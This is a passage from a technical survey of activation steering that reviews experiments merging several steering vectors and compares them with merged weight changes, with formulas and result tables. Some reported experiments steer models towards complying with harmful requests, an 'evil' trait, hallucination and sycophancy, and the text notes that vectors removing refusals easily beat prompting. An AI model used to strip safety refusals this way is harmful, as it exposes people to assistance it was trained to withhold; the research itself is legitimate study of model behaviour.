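Steering every token nearly eliminated the models' ability to do arithmetic. Steering only four prompt tokens preserved much more of that ability, but on these long prompts it steered the two Gemma models less effectively. The four-token vectors were better at both preserving arithmetic and steering only in the 32-billion-parameter model, and prompting still beat them in accuracy and steering score.

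## Experiments that merge several steering vectors

Vector merging means adding or averaging several steering vectors and steering with the result. Researchers use it to change several behaviours at once, for example to make a model answer in German and keep its answers short. They also use it to improve a single task that seems to draw on several traits. In both cases, the vectors can interfere with each other.

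### Sums and averages in two dimensions

Suppose the steering vector for one behaviour is a = (1, 0), and b is a second steering vector. The table shows the components of their sum and average along the directions of a and b.

| b | Cosine with a | a + b | Sum along a | Sum along b | Average along a | Average along b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
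| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1.8, 2.4) | −0.6 | (−0.8, 2.4) | −0.8 | 2.4 | −0.4 | 1.2 |

Perpendicular vectors keep their full push when added. Overlapping vectors strengthen each other, so each behaviour gets a push of 1.6 instead of the 1 the engineer tuned for, which could be enough to damage the text. Partly opposed vectors keep only 0.4 of their push, and exact opposites cancel. In the last row, b is three times as long as a, and the sum points away from a. Raw differences in means vary in length, so a long vector can reverse the push of a short one in this way.

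Averaging N perpendicular steering vectors of equal length reduces each one's contribution to 1/N of its original size. Multiplying the coefficient α by N restores the full contributions, but the combined vector then moves the activation √N times as far as any one of them would alone, which is further than the engineer allowed for when tuning each vector separately.

Better weights can undo some interference. If a and b both have length 1 and their cosine is c, a merged vector with a component of 1 along a and 0 along b needs the weights

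1/(1 − c²) for a and −c/(1 − c²) for b

For c = 0.6, these coefficients are 1.6 and −0.9. For c = 0.94, they are 8.6 and −8.1, so any error in either vector grows about eightfold. Controlling two nearly parallel vectors separately is therefore possible in theory but very sensitive to small errors in the vectors.

The angle between two steering vectors does not determine whether their effects on behaviour interfere. The direction that changes a behaviour most may differ from that of its steering vector, so perpendicular vectors can still interfere and overlapping ones may not.

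### Five behaviours in one vector

*Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, 2024) is an early test of merging five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat: opposition to immigration, agreeableness, myopia (preferring a smaller reward now), sycophancy about politics, and wealth-seeking. Each behaviour had a dataset of about 1,000 two-choice questions. The paper used 500 of these to compute a difference in means, 200 to choose the settings, and the rest to test the result.

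The researchers first tuned each vector separately, trying 14 strengths at 8 layers in both directions. They discarded settings at which more than 5% of the answers were invalid, or at which the model gave the same answer more than 95% of the time. Layers 10 and 15 worked best. At layer 15, four of the vectors could increase or decrease their behaviours, but sycophancy hardly changed.

They then merged all five vectors at one layer in eight ways, which cover every combination of three choices:

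- take the sum or the mean
- weight each vector by its own best strength, or by 1
- add the merged vector or subtract it

Merged vectors mostly had smaller effects than the separate vectors, often in the wrong direction. Only myopia showed a substantial effect in the intended direction. Adding the weighted sum raised myopia more than the myopia vector did alone, but subtracting it also raised myopia. No merge kept a substantial effect on wealth-seeking. Adding the merged vector generally made the model less opposed to immigration, and subtracting it made the model more opposed. Some merges made the model give nearly the same answer to every question.

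Part of this failure comes from the merging rules. The unweighted mean shrinks each vector to a fifth of its length. For the weighted merges, the tuning kept whichever strength changed a behaviour most, even if the change was tiny. At layer 15, the sycophancy vector therefore got a strength of 5 for subtraction, more than half of the total weight of 9.5, although it had almost no effect on sycophancy.

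The last experiment in the paper added each behaviour's vector at a different layer, ranging from layer 11 for myopia to layer 15 for opposition to immigration, and varied one shared strength from −2 to 2. Myopia and wealth-seeking responded about as much as they did to their own vectors alone. The effects on the other two steerable behaviours were smaller and less reliable. Agreeableness shifted in the opposite direction to the one intended at small strengths, and opposition to immigration responded only at small strengths. The model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points at strengths of −1 and 1.

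Van der Weij and colleagues conclude that adding vectors at separate layers is more promising than merging them into one. However, the residual stream carries every added vector forward to later layers, so by layer 15 it contains roughly the sum of all five with either method. The improvement might come from adding each vector at the layer it was computed for, or from the way the layers in between react to one vector before the next is added. It might also come from the choice of strength, since the test with separate layers covered 81 strengths and each merged vector was tested at only one.

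### Separate layers for separate behaviours

More recent work has had more success with plain addition. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) steered four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters towards another language, compliance with harmful requests, and brevity. They scaled each vector to length 1 and tested it alone at four layers and five strengths. The language vector worked best at an early layer, and the other two worked best nearer the middle (layers 6 and 14 of 32, respectively, in Llama 3.1 8B).

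The researchers then added the vectors together, using the layers and strengths chosen for each one individually. They scored the outputs on a measure that combined success at each behaviour with relevance. In all four models, steering towards a language and harmful compliance scored higher than a prompt asking for both. Steering towards a language and brevity generally scored lower than a prompt. Steering towards all three scored higher than a prompt, but the results varied more between languages.

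The comparison with prompting makes two of these results look better than they are. Models trained for safety often refuse harmful requests regardless of the prompt, so any vector that stops them refusing will beat prompting by a wide margin. Prompting did better than merged vectors on the combination of language and brevity, which is the fairer test of merging.

Kang and colleagues suggest that the cosine similarity between vectors predicts which ones combine well. The vectors for language and harmful compliance were nearly perpendicular at every depth, while those for language and brevity overlapped slightly in the later layers. But the experiment added both vectors in the first half of the model, where they overlapped little, so overlap is a doubtful explanation for the weaker result with language and brevity. Three behaviours are also too few to establish a rule.

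Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, compared adding two steering vectors to the same layers with a staggered layout, in which the second vector starts one layer later. Their system takes a user's ratings of 19 values, such as tradition or achievement, and adds a vector for each of the two that matter most to that user among those relevant to the question. They searched over both layouts and the steering strength in Llama 3.1 8B, using 132 scenarios. They gave equal weight to the logical quality of the answers and to the increase in the target values, and selected the staggered layout, with one vector at layers 15 to 20 and the other at layers 16 to 21.

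The two vectors still share five of their six layers, so this result is weak evidence about whether behaviours need separate layers. The effects were useful but had substantial drawbacks. The table shows the rank correlation between the user's values and those a judge found in the answer, along with the answer's logical quality on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | Match with the user's values | Logical quality |
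|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Two steering vectors | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| Prompt naming the relevant values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Prompt and vectors | 0.48 | 3.16 |

Poole and Jahanbakhsh limited the system to two vectors because further ones tended to dilute each other and make the text less coherent.

### Averaging personas

In *BILLY*, Pai, Wang and colleagues (2025) merged vectors to make a model more creative. They used a version of the Persona Vectors pipeline to compute difference-in-means vectors for personas such as an environmentalist and a creative professional. They then averaged four of these vectors and added the average at layer 20 with a strength of 2, so each persona had an effective strength of 0.5.

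GPT-4o-mini graded answers to four kinds of creativity question, such as unusual uses for a mug. Steered answers from Llama 3.1 8B averaged 4.4 out of 5 for originality, compared with 3.3 without steering and 3.4 with a prompt that described several roles. A discussion between several copies of the model, each playing one role, scored 3.5 and took about 25 times as long as steering. Grades for the amount of detail differed less, at 4.7 for steering and 4.4 to 4.6 for the other methods. Eleven volunteers who graded a small sample also preferred the steered answers.

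It is less clear that merging was responsible. When Pai and colleagues varied the number of personas from one to seven, every mixture that included the creative professional scored very well. Scores improved noticeably when they went from that persona alone to three personas, but adding four more brought no clear gain. Adding personas at the same α also weakens the creative vector, which may have been too strong at full length. Steering with the creative vector alone at a third of the strength would show whether the other two personas contributed anything.

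The model's answers offer some evidence that the two personas combined. Asked to redesign a hospital, the model suggested community gardens when steered with the environmentalist vector and a "Bioluminous Biome" with the creative one. With both, it suggested "Fractal Forests" growing in glass domes, which combines the environmentalist persona's subject with the creative persona's style. Pai and colleagues acknowledge that plain averaging cannot predictably control how personas interact, and propose learning a weight for each one.

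### Vectors that nearly coincide

Learned weights help little if all the vectors point in nearly the same direction. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, had this problem with 21 organisational values, such as integrity, confidentiality and innovation. They first computed each value's vector by contrasting answers that followed all the values relevant to a workplace scenario with answers that violated them all. The average cosine similarity between these vectors was 0.91 to 0.94 in three models, because each vector mostly captured general obedience to the rules and little about its own value.

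Their remedy, VIAS, changes the training data. The model answers each scenario twice, once with a prompt that lists all the relevant values and once with one of them left out. The researchers keep the pair only if the first answer follows the omitted value, the second does not, and both follow at least half of the others. This filter kept 384 to 803 of roughly 3,000 pairs per model. The average absolute cosine fell to about 0.1 in Qwen and Mistral and to 0.45 in Phi.

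The table shows the percentage of 800 test scenarios in which a judge found that the answer followed every relevant value. The weighted merge removes each vector's overlap with those already processed, then gives less weight to noisy vectors.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 60.8 | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| Prompt listing the values | 67.4 | 72.1 | 60.5 |
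| Overlapping vectors, average | 60.4 | 65.8 | 61.6 |
| VIAS, average | 62.4 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| VIAS, weighted | 61.9 | 63.9 | 62.6 |
| VIAS, weighted, relevant values only | 60.2 | 65.9 | 61.6 |
| Prompt and VIAS, average | 69.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 |
| Prompt and VIAS, weighted | 69.1 | 75.5 | 69.2 |

Combining VIAS with a prompt scored highest in all three models, although its lead over the prompt alone was not statistically significant in Qwen or Mistral. Weighting the vectors usually scored slightly worse than a plain average. Merging only the vectors for the values relevant to each scenario did not reliably help either, though it should have if each vector controlled its own value.

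Mittal and colleagues tested this control by steering towards one value at a time and dividing the change in that value by the average absolute change in the others. The ratio was −0.53 in Qwen and −0.14 in Mistral, where compliance with the target value fell on average, and 0.45 in Phi, where it rose by less than the other values changed. Reducing the overlap between the vectors was not enough to make each one control its value independently.

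### Steer2Adapt: searching for the weights

In tuned merging, a search or training procedure chooses the weights. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Adapt*, start from five ready-made vectors, called a basis, and search for the mixture that most improves a given task. For reasoning tasks, the basis vectors are the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For safety tasks, they are fairness, sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and lawfulness. The merged vector is

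v = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α₅v₅

where each weight lies between −2 and 2. The search therefore has to find five numbers instead of the thousands in a new steering vector, and it can do so with few examples. Han and colleagues used twelve per task, half of which the unsteered model answered correctly.

The objective rewards improvement on the questions the model got wrong and penalises harm to those it got right:

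J = Σ (rise in log-probability of the correct answer) − Σ (20 · flip + 10 · drop)

The first sum is over the wrong answers, and the second is over the right ones. Flip is 1 if steering turns a right answer into a wrong one. Drop is 1 if the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer shrinks by more than a small tolerance. A flip usually carries a total penalty of 30, because the lead shrinks as well.

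For example, suppose a mixture raises the correct answer's log-probability by 2 on three of the six questions the model got wrong, but makes the model less sure of one answer it got right. Then J = 6 − 10 = −4, which is worse than not steering. If the mixture produced the same rise on all six questions, J would be 12 − 10 = 2. The search would then accept the mixture, because the total gain can exceed a penalty that is larger than the gain from any one question.

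To maximise J, Han and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which suits problems where each trial is expensive:

1. Try 50 mixtures spread evenly over the allowed range.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts J for untried mixtures and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Try the mixture with the highest expected improvement over the best one so far. This favours mixtures with a high predicted J or high uncertainty.
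4. Update the model and repeat, for 350 more trials.

The whole search takes 400 evaluations and no training of the language model. The table compares its results, averaged over five reasoning and four safety tasks, with those of two single-vector baselines. One, Contrastive Activation Addition, computes a vector from the task's own examples. The other tries each basis vector at four strengths and keeps the best.

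| Model | Unsteered | Contrastive Activation Addition | Best basis vector | Steer2Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.9 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 72.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72.7 | 69.9 | 72.8 | 75.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.2 | 58.1 | 60.4 | 62.0 |

Across all 27 combinations of task and model, Steer2Adapt raised the score by an average of 4.6 points and the best basis vector by 1.8. The largest advantage over both single vectors was on refusal in Qwen, where Steer2Adapt scored 88.5 and the better single vector 79.2. A single vector did better in six combinations:

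| Task | Model | Best single vector | Steer2Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Qwen | 79.8 | 79.7 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen | 68.4 | 65.9 |
| Letter-counting game | Mistral | 50.9 | 50.3 |
| Sycophancy | Mistral | 87.6 | 84.7 |
| Hallucination | Mistral | 56.5 | 54.0 |
| Bias | Mistral | 55.5 | 51.8 |

Only the two sycophancy results clearly exceed the variation between the five runs of each method. They are informative because a mixture can reproduce any basis vector by setting its other four weights to zero. In Mistral, the winning sycophancy vector was one of these basis vectors, so the search could have found a mixture at least as good. The search may have missed it, or twelve examples may have been too few to identify it.

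The chosen weights are sometimes easy to interpret. For coding, the search increased conscientiousness and reduced openness. For the bias test, it relied mostly on honesty and reduced fairness, a mixture that an engineer choosing weights by the vectors' names would probably not have picked.

### Merging or searching?

The comparison in *Steer2Adapt* does not show how much merging contributes, because the search for the merged vector used 400 trials, while the search over single basis vectors used 20 in total. The merged weights could also range from -2 to 2, while the single-vector strengths stopped at 1. Some of the gain might therefore come from applying one vector more strongly.

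One of the paper's tests rules out the search as the only cause of the higher scores. Han and colleagues repeated the search on the reasoning tasks in Llama with the five safety vectors as the basis. The average score was 62.7, compared with 61.9 without steering and 66.9 with the personality vectors, so searching among unsuitable vectors achieved little. (The paper gives identical scores for code and logic in this test, so one of them may be an error.) Adding a few irrelevant vectors to the personality basis gave 65.8 to 66.3, so extra vectors brought no benefit by themselves.

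This leaves open whether the gain came from mixing vectors or from using one suitable vector at a better strength. Bao and colleagues learned a single vector's strength along with its direction, and showed that tuning can matter a great deal. A fair test would tune a single vector with the same objective, range and 400 trials, using the spare trials to choose a layer.

Some comparisons have the opposite bias because they tune the merged vector too little. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) proposes trained input tokens as an alternative to vectors. Its summed-vector baseline adds each behaviour's vector at layer 10 with a strength of 3, which the researchers chose by testing one behaviour at a time. As the example with overlapping vectors shows, a strength that suits each vector alone can be wrong for their sum.

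### Weights that change with every token

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, separate these factors better by keeping the vectors fixed and changing only how the method sets their strengths. They steer at every layer, and each behaviour i has a gate which, like the one in PSR, computes the strength from the current activation:

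h′ = h + Σ αᵢvᵢ, with αᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ

Here vᵢ is a difference in means scaled to length 1, and training adjusts only wᵢ and bᵢ. Unlike the gate in PSR, these gates can be negative, which subtracts their vectors. Training makes sample responses with the desired behaviour more probable. A penalty keeps the gates near the best constant strength, because training might otherwise leave them with almost no effect.

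The researchers combined each of nine languages with each of 14 behaviours, such as formality, humour and refusal, in nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the average score over the 126 pairs. Scores range from 0 to 100 and combine success at both the language and the behaviour with relevance.

| How the method sets the strengths | Score |
|---|---|
| Constants, tuned for each behaviour alone | 49.6 |
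| Gates, trained for each behaviour alone | 64.8 |
| Gates, with the second retrained alongside the first | 78.3 |
| Gates, trained together | 82.5 |
| Prompting, no vectors | 72.4 |

The same vectors scored between 49.6 and 82.5, depending on how they were combined. Letting the strength vary by token accounted for 15 points of this range, and training the gates together accounted for another 18. Only the methods that trained the gates together beat prompting. Plain addition failed even though the vectors were nearly perpendicular. Steering at every layer may make this worse, since each vector then changes the activations that the others are added to at all later layers.

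After joint training, the gates often had opposite signs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of positions where they had the same sign fell from 71% to 39%, so at most positions one gate added its vector while another subtracted its own. No constant weights could reproduce this pattern. But the constants in the first row came from separate searches, and a joint search might have found better ones. The jointly trained gates also had the advantage of being trained on sample responses that showed both behaviours. It would be useful to compare them with a single vector trained on the same responses, which might capture the combination without any merging.

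Joint gates remove one of the main advantages of merging, since an engineer can no longer compute vectors separately and combine them freely. Each of the 126 pairs needs its own round of training. However, the gates also worked in six languages that were not in the training data, so not every new combination requires more training.

Gurgurov and colleagues tested two other automatic methods on the same pairs, and both scored lower than the plain constants. K-Steering scored 43.2. It trains a classifier to recognise all the behaviours in an activation and steers along the classifier's gradient, so the direction changes with the activation. ORBIT scored 48.2 and needs no training. It rotates activations within the space spanned by the behaviours' directions and sets the steering strength at each token.

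They also describe two earlier approaches. MAT-Steer jointly learns the vectors and a strength for each token, and penalizes overlap between vectors. When they tried to reproduce it, the second behaviour often barely appeared, though they do not take this as proof that the method fails in general. Dynamic Activation Composition runs the model twice for each token and sets each behaviour's strength according to how much the two runs' predictions differ. It measures each behaviour separately, so it does not account for the changes the other vectors cause.

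A different way to tune a merge is to specify what the combination should do to the model's predictions. *First-Order Steering* trains its merging procedure to match the following target, where p₀ is the unsteered probability of a token, pₖ its probability with vector k alone, and sₖ the chosen strength of that vector:

log q = log p₀ + Σ sₖ (log pₖ − log p₀)

The procedure then rescales q so that the probabilities sum to 1. If one vector triples the odds of one word against another and a second vector doubles them, applying both at full strength should multiply the odds by six. The first vector at half strength should multiply them by √3, or about 1.7. Training covers a grid of strengths, so the user can adjust each one afterwards without searching again. Under this target, interference is any departure from adding the separate effects together. This definition is sensible when the behaviours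 are compatible, but for a pair like brevity and thoroughness, the two effects largely cancel even if the merge is perfect.

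## Experiments that compare steering with merged model weights

Engineers can also combine behaviours by merging weight changes. They can train one copy of a model to write in bullet points and another to write archaic English, then add both sets of weight changes to the original model, which should give it both styles. Most research on such merges measures accuracy on tasks like mathematics or image classification, so the results are hard to compare with those from steering. Two papers from 2026, however, test steering vectors and weight changes on the same behaviours in the same models. The weight changes usually had larger effects, but most of the steering was applied at a single layer.

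### Task arithmetic

Task arithmetic adds task vectors to a model's weights. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and τ₁ to τₙ for the task vectors of n fine-tuned models, the merged weights are

θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

with a strength λ that the engineer chooses on validation data. For a single task vector, λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the weights the opposite way.

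Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, used a negative λ to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They fine-tuned the model on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model lowered the share from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither toxicity nor perplexity. Turner and colleagues' steering vectors reduced toxicity much less, but they were tested on different models and prompts.

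Adding task vectors worked well in image classifiers. Models with two of them added kept 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models on average, and the best model with all eight added kept 91.2%.

The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that adding task vectors relies on their being nearly perpendicular, much as adding steering vectors does. In *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) interprets a task vector as roughly a step along the gradient of the training objective. On this view, adding task vectors and adding small vectors to an activation both work because small changes combine almost linearly.

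*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) finds that when two task vectors are added to a model, its internal features are approximately the sum of the features of two models with one task vector each. Merging weights would then be close to adding changes in activations, though these changes vary with the input.

### TIES and DARE

If two task vectors change the same weight in opposite directions, adding them cancels part of both changes. TIES, from Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, reduces this loss in three steps:

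1. Trim each task vector by keeping only its largest entries, usually the top 20%, and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining entries across the task vectors and note the sign of the total.
3. Average only the entries that have this sign.

For example, if three task vectors have entries of 0.9, −0.4 and −0.3 for some weight, the total is positive, so the merged entry is 0.9. A plain average would be 0.07. In a test on the language model T5-Large, TIES scored 76.9 and task arithmetic 73.3, while the separate fine-tuned models averaged 88.8.

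*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2023) introduces DARE, which sets a random share p of each task vector's entries to zero and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.5, the entries (0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3) might become (0, 0.8, 0.2, 0). Rescaling keeps the vector's expected contribution to each layer's output unchanged, and the vectors overlap less when added because more of their entries are zero. Yu and colleagues could often drop 90% of the entries, and sometimes 99%, with little loss of performance. The method stops working when training has changed the weights by larger amounts, as happens with further training on a lot of new text.

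### Deriving a steering vector from a weight change

*First-Order Steering* starts from a merge and asks what it does to the activation at one layer. If the engineer adds n weight changes at strengths s₁ to sₙ, the activation is a function h(x, s) of the input x and the strengths. For small strengths, Taylor's theorem gives

h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + Σ sₖ ∂h/∂sₖ

where the derivatives are those at zero strength. Each derivative is a vector in activation space, and it shows how the activation begins to move as weight change k is added. It differs from prompt to prompt, so the method averages it over many prompts and uses the average as the steering vector.

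This introduces two errors. One comes from treating a curve as a straight line, and it is at most ½‖s‖² times a measure of the largest curvature between zero and s. Suppose an activation has a single entry, which equals 2 + 3s + 0.5s². At s = 1 the true value is 5.5, and the straight-line approximation, 2 + 3s, gives 5. The second derivative is 1, so the bound is 0.5, which equals the error in this example.

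Averaging the derivative over prompts gives a mean squared error of at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between any two inputs in the data and Q is the fastest rate at which the derivative changes with the input. If the derivative is 3 on one prompt and 1 on another, the average is 2 and the squared error is 1 on both. The derivative changes by 2 between these inputs, so LQ is at least 2 and the bound is at least 2.

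Both bounds apply to the activation, not behaviour, so a small error doesn't guarantee that the vector will work. They do suggest what properties a merge should have if it will be turned into vectors. HeRD-Merging, the paper's trained merging procedure from the previous section, is meant to produce such merges. It adds a correction matrix for each combination of behaviours to the ordinary sum of weight changes. The correction for a pair has strength s₁s₂, so it disappears when only one of the two behaviours is in use. After training these matrices, the procedure scales them to keep the curvature and the variation between prompts small.

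### Three styles in three models

The comparison in *First-Order Steering* uses three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points, and pompous archaic language. The researchers had GPT-5.5 rewrite about 10,000 conversations in each style and trained a low-rank adapter on each set. They then tested every combination of the three styles on 100 prompts. They checked for each style in the answers with a small classifier that had near-perfect accuracy on separate test data.

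The table shows the percentage of answers that had a requested style, averaged over the styles and over all combinations that include them. The researchers chose the layer for one-layer steering by the signal-to-noise ratio that Bhattarai and Alhanai found to predict steerability.

| Method | Layers | Qwen 2.5 VL 3B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 4 E2B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Activation Addition | one | 24.5 | 31.6 | 26.2 | 27.4 |
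| Transport map | one | 25.4 | 34.3 | 31.3 | 30.3 |
| First-order vectors from task arithmetic | one | 55.4 | 40.7 | 31.8 | 42.6 |
| First-order vectors from HeRD-Merging | one | 64.7 | 42.5 | 32.0 | 46.4 |
| First-order vectors from HeRD-Merging | all | 81.2 | 35.4 | 34.3 | 50.3 |
| Merged weights, TIES | all | 60.5 | 61.8 | 60.3 | 60.9 |
| Merged weights, task arithmetic | all | 89.4 | 76.7 | 68.5 | 78.2 |
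| Merged weights, DARE and task arithmetic | all | 90.2 | 76.1 | 69.3 | 78.5 |
| Merged weights, HeRD-Merging | all | 92.4 | 78.9 | 68.5 | 79.9 |

The derived vectors beat the other steering methods on average, but almost all of the advantage comes from Qwen. On Mistral and Gemma, the vectors from HeRD-Merging beat the best other method by only 3.3 and 0.7 percentage points. On these three models, the merged weights did far better than any one-layer steering, except for TIES on Qwen.

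The comparison between vectors and weights is unfair because the vectors acted at one layer and the merges at all of them. Adding first-order vectors at every layer tests how much the number of layers matters. In Qwen, this closed about 60% of the gap between one-layer steering and the merged weights. In Gemma it closed very little, and in Mistral it made steering worse.

The remaining difference could come from the straight-line approximation or from averaging over prompts. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) gives some evidence for the first explanation. It found that adding task vectors to linear approximations of image classifiers gave clearly lower accuracy than adding them to the original networks. But the results for different styles suggest averaging. Merged weights made Gemma use analogies in about 62% of answers, while first-order vectors did so in 0.5%. For bullet points,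 the figures were 93% and 60%. Adding the same vector for every prompt can make a bullet point the likely start of every line, but a good analogy depends on the subject, so it may require a change that varies with the prompt.

TIES may have scored low because it discards 80% of each task vector without rescaling the rest, which makes the total change smaller. Applying DARE first, which does rescale, raised the average from 60.9% to 77.8%.

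The steering baselines may also be weaker than necessary, because the researchers took each method's settings from the paper that introduced it instead of tuning them for these models. Some settings were clearly too strong. For example, Contrastive Activation Addition made Mistral answer a question about television programmes with invented words such as "quambleence". The classifiers check only for style, so they could miss such damage, and the researchers did not test fluency or accuracy separately.

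The paper also doesn't list scores for the unsteered models, so the percentages are not effect sizes. RE-Control, a steering method whose sample answers look mostly ordinary, scored 33% for bullet points and 13% overall. If the unsteered models score close to this, the effect of Contrastive Activation Addition is about half its listed score.

First-order vectors may have little practical use, because computing them requires trained adapters, and anyone who has those can merge them and get a larger effect. The vectors are more useful for studying what an adapter does at a given layer.

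### Turning a steering vector into a weight change

In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) take a difference in mean activations from the Persona Vectors pipeline and build it into the model's weights. The method requires no fine-tuning, and the modified model needs no special software to run.

The edit applies to a weight matrix W whose output goes into the residual stream. Singular value decomposition writes W as a sum of simple parts. Each part measures the input along a direction rᵢ, multiplies the result by a number σᵢ, and sends it out along some output direction. The method keeps the input directions and the numbers, but replaces every output direction with the steering direction u, scaled to length 1:

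W′ = W + α u qᵀ, with q = Σ ±σᵢrᵢ

It chooses each sign so that the part contributes positively on the average input for the trait. The edit is rank-one, so everything it adds to the output lies along one direction. Before multiplication by α, the edit has the same Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) as W, so a given α makes the same relative change to every matrix.

For an input x, the new output is

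W′x = Wx + α(q·x)u

This is steering along u with a strength that depends on the input. Suppose W multiplies the first entry of its input by 3 and the second by 1, and the average input is (1, −2). Then q is (3, −1). At α = 0.1, the method pushes the average input by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 along u, the input (1, 2) by only 0.1, and the input (0, 2) by −0.2, which is in the wrong direction. The method therefore resembles the gated steering of Heyman and Vandeputte, but its gate comes from the existing weights instead of training.

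If two traits have the same average input, adding their edits is equivalent to building one edit from the sum of their steering directions. Perin and colleagues estimate the average input separately for each trait, so the equivalence is only approximate.

### Trait scores and what they cost

Perin and colleagues compared their edits with steering at one layer, ordinary task vectors, and contrastive weight steering. Contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger introduced in 2025, fine-tunes one copy of the model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, subtracts the second copy's weights from the first's, and adds a multiple of the difference to the original model. Like a difference in means, the subtraction should cancel what both copies learned, such as the format of the answers.

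Each cell in the table shows three numbers: the trait score from 0 to 100 given by GPT-4.1-mini, accuracy on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), and accuracy on GSM8K (a set of arithmetic word problems). Where a method had settings to tune, Perin and colleagues picked the ones that gave the highest trait score while keeping average coherence at 70 or above.

| Model and trait | Unedited | Steering | Training-free edit | Task vector | Contrastive weight steering |
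|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, evil | 0 / 68 / 77 | 14 / 67 / 76 | 63 / 68 / 76 | 96 / 65 / 60 | 91 / 68 / 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hallucination | 17 / 68 / 77 | 62 / 67 / 73 | 99 / 68 / 73 | 95 / 66 / 76 | 99 / 63 / 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy | 4 / 68 / 77 | 64 / 67 / 75 | 95 / 68 / 75 | 90 / 66 / 76 | 87 / 68 / 77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, evil | 0 / 72 / 79 | 9 / 72 / 78 | 62 / 72 / 79 | 74 / 72 / 74 | 66 / 72 / 77 |
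| Qwen 2.5 7B, hallucination | 11 / 72 / 79 | 89 / 72 / 72 | 100 / 71 / 74 | 74 / 71 / 80 | 100 / 71 / 64 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, sycophancy | 4 / 72 / 79 | 90 / 72 / 76 | 90 / 72 / 77 | 60 / 72 / 78 | 91 / 72 / 64 |
| Average | 6 / 70 / 78 | 55 / 70 / 75 | 85 / 70 / 76 | 81 / 69 / 74 | 89 / 69 / 65 |

Steering changed the trait score by an average of 49 points, compared with 79 for the training-free edit, 75 for task vectors and 83 for contrastive weight steering. Much of this gap comes from the evil trait, which steering barely produced in either model. On Qwen, steering beat task vectors by 30 points on sycophancy and 15 on hallucination, but it reduced arithmetic accuracy more in both cases.

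Weight methods sometimes did serious damage that didn't show up in the trait and coherence scores. Contrastive weight steering towards hallucination cut Llama's arithmetic accuracy from 77% to 36%, and the task vector for evil cut it to 60%. Hallucination itself may cause part of the first loss, since a model that has learned to make things up may also make up its calculations. But it can't explain all of the damage, because subtracting the same weight change, which should make Llama more truthful, reduced its arithmetic accuracy to 0.3%.

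The training-free edit kept arithmetic accuracy within about five points of the unedited model's. Steer2Edit, an earlier method for turning steering vectors into weight edits, had an average trait score of 58 and lowered MMLU accuracy by 4 to 8 points.

Perin and colleagues chose which layers to change with the training-free edit separately for each trait, using 6 to 17 layers, but they always steered at the same layer in each model. To check whether this extra tuning explained the edit's better results, they ran both methods at layer 16 of Llama over a range of strengths. They also tried steering at the output of the attention step, where the weight edit acts. The edit still gave stronger traits for the same loss of MMLU accuracy.

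Perin and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from putting the change in the weights, but the formula only supports the narrower conclusion that it comes from varying the strength with the input. An activation method that added α(q·x)u at the same place would produce exactly the same outputs. Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer gated steering may well match the merged weights. It was much stronger than one-layer steering in their experiments, but neither Perin and colleagues' paper nor *First-Order Steering* tests it.

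The size of these effects depends heavily on the test. The training-free edit raised Llama's hallucination score from the judge from 17 to 99, but lowered Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, only from 37.6% to 35.0%. The same edit lowered Qwen's accuracy from 48.0% to 28.3%. So making a model invent answers in conversation doesn't always change which answer it prefers from a list.

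### Suppressing several traits together

Perin and colleagues also reversed each change, without retuning it, and gave the models prompts designed to bring out the trait. The unedited models had an average trait score of 83. Steering reduced it to 42, task vectors to 23, contrastive weight steering to 6 and the training-free edit to 3. Steering again beat the task vector in one case, lowering evil in Qwen from 70 to 13, while the task vector lowered it to 24.

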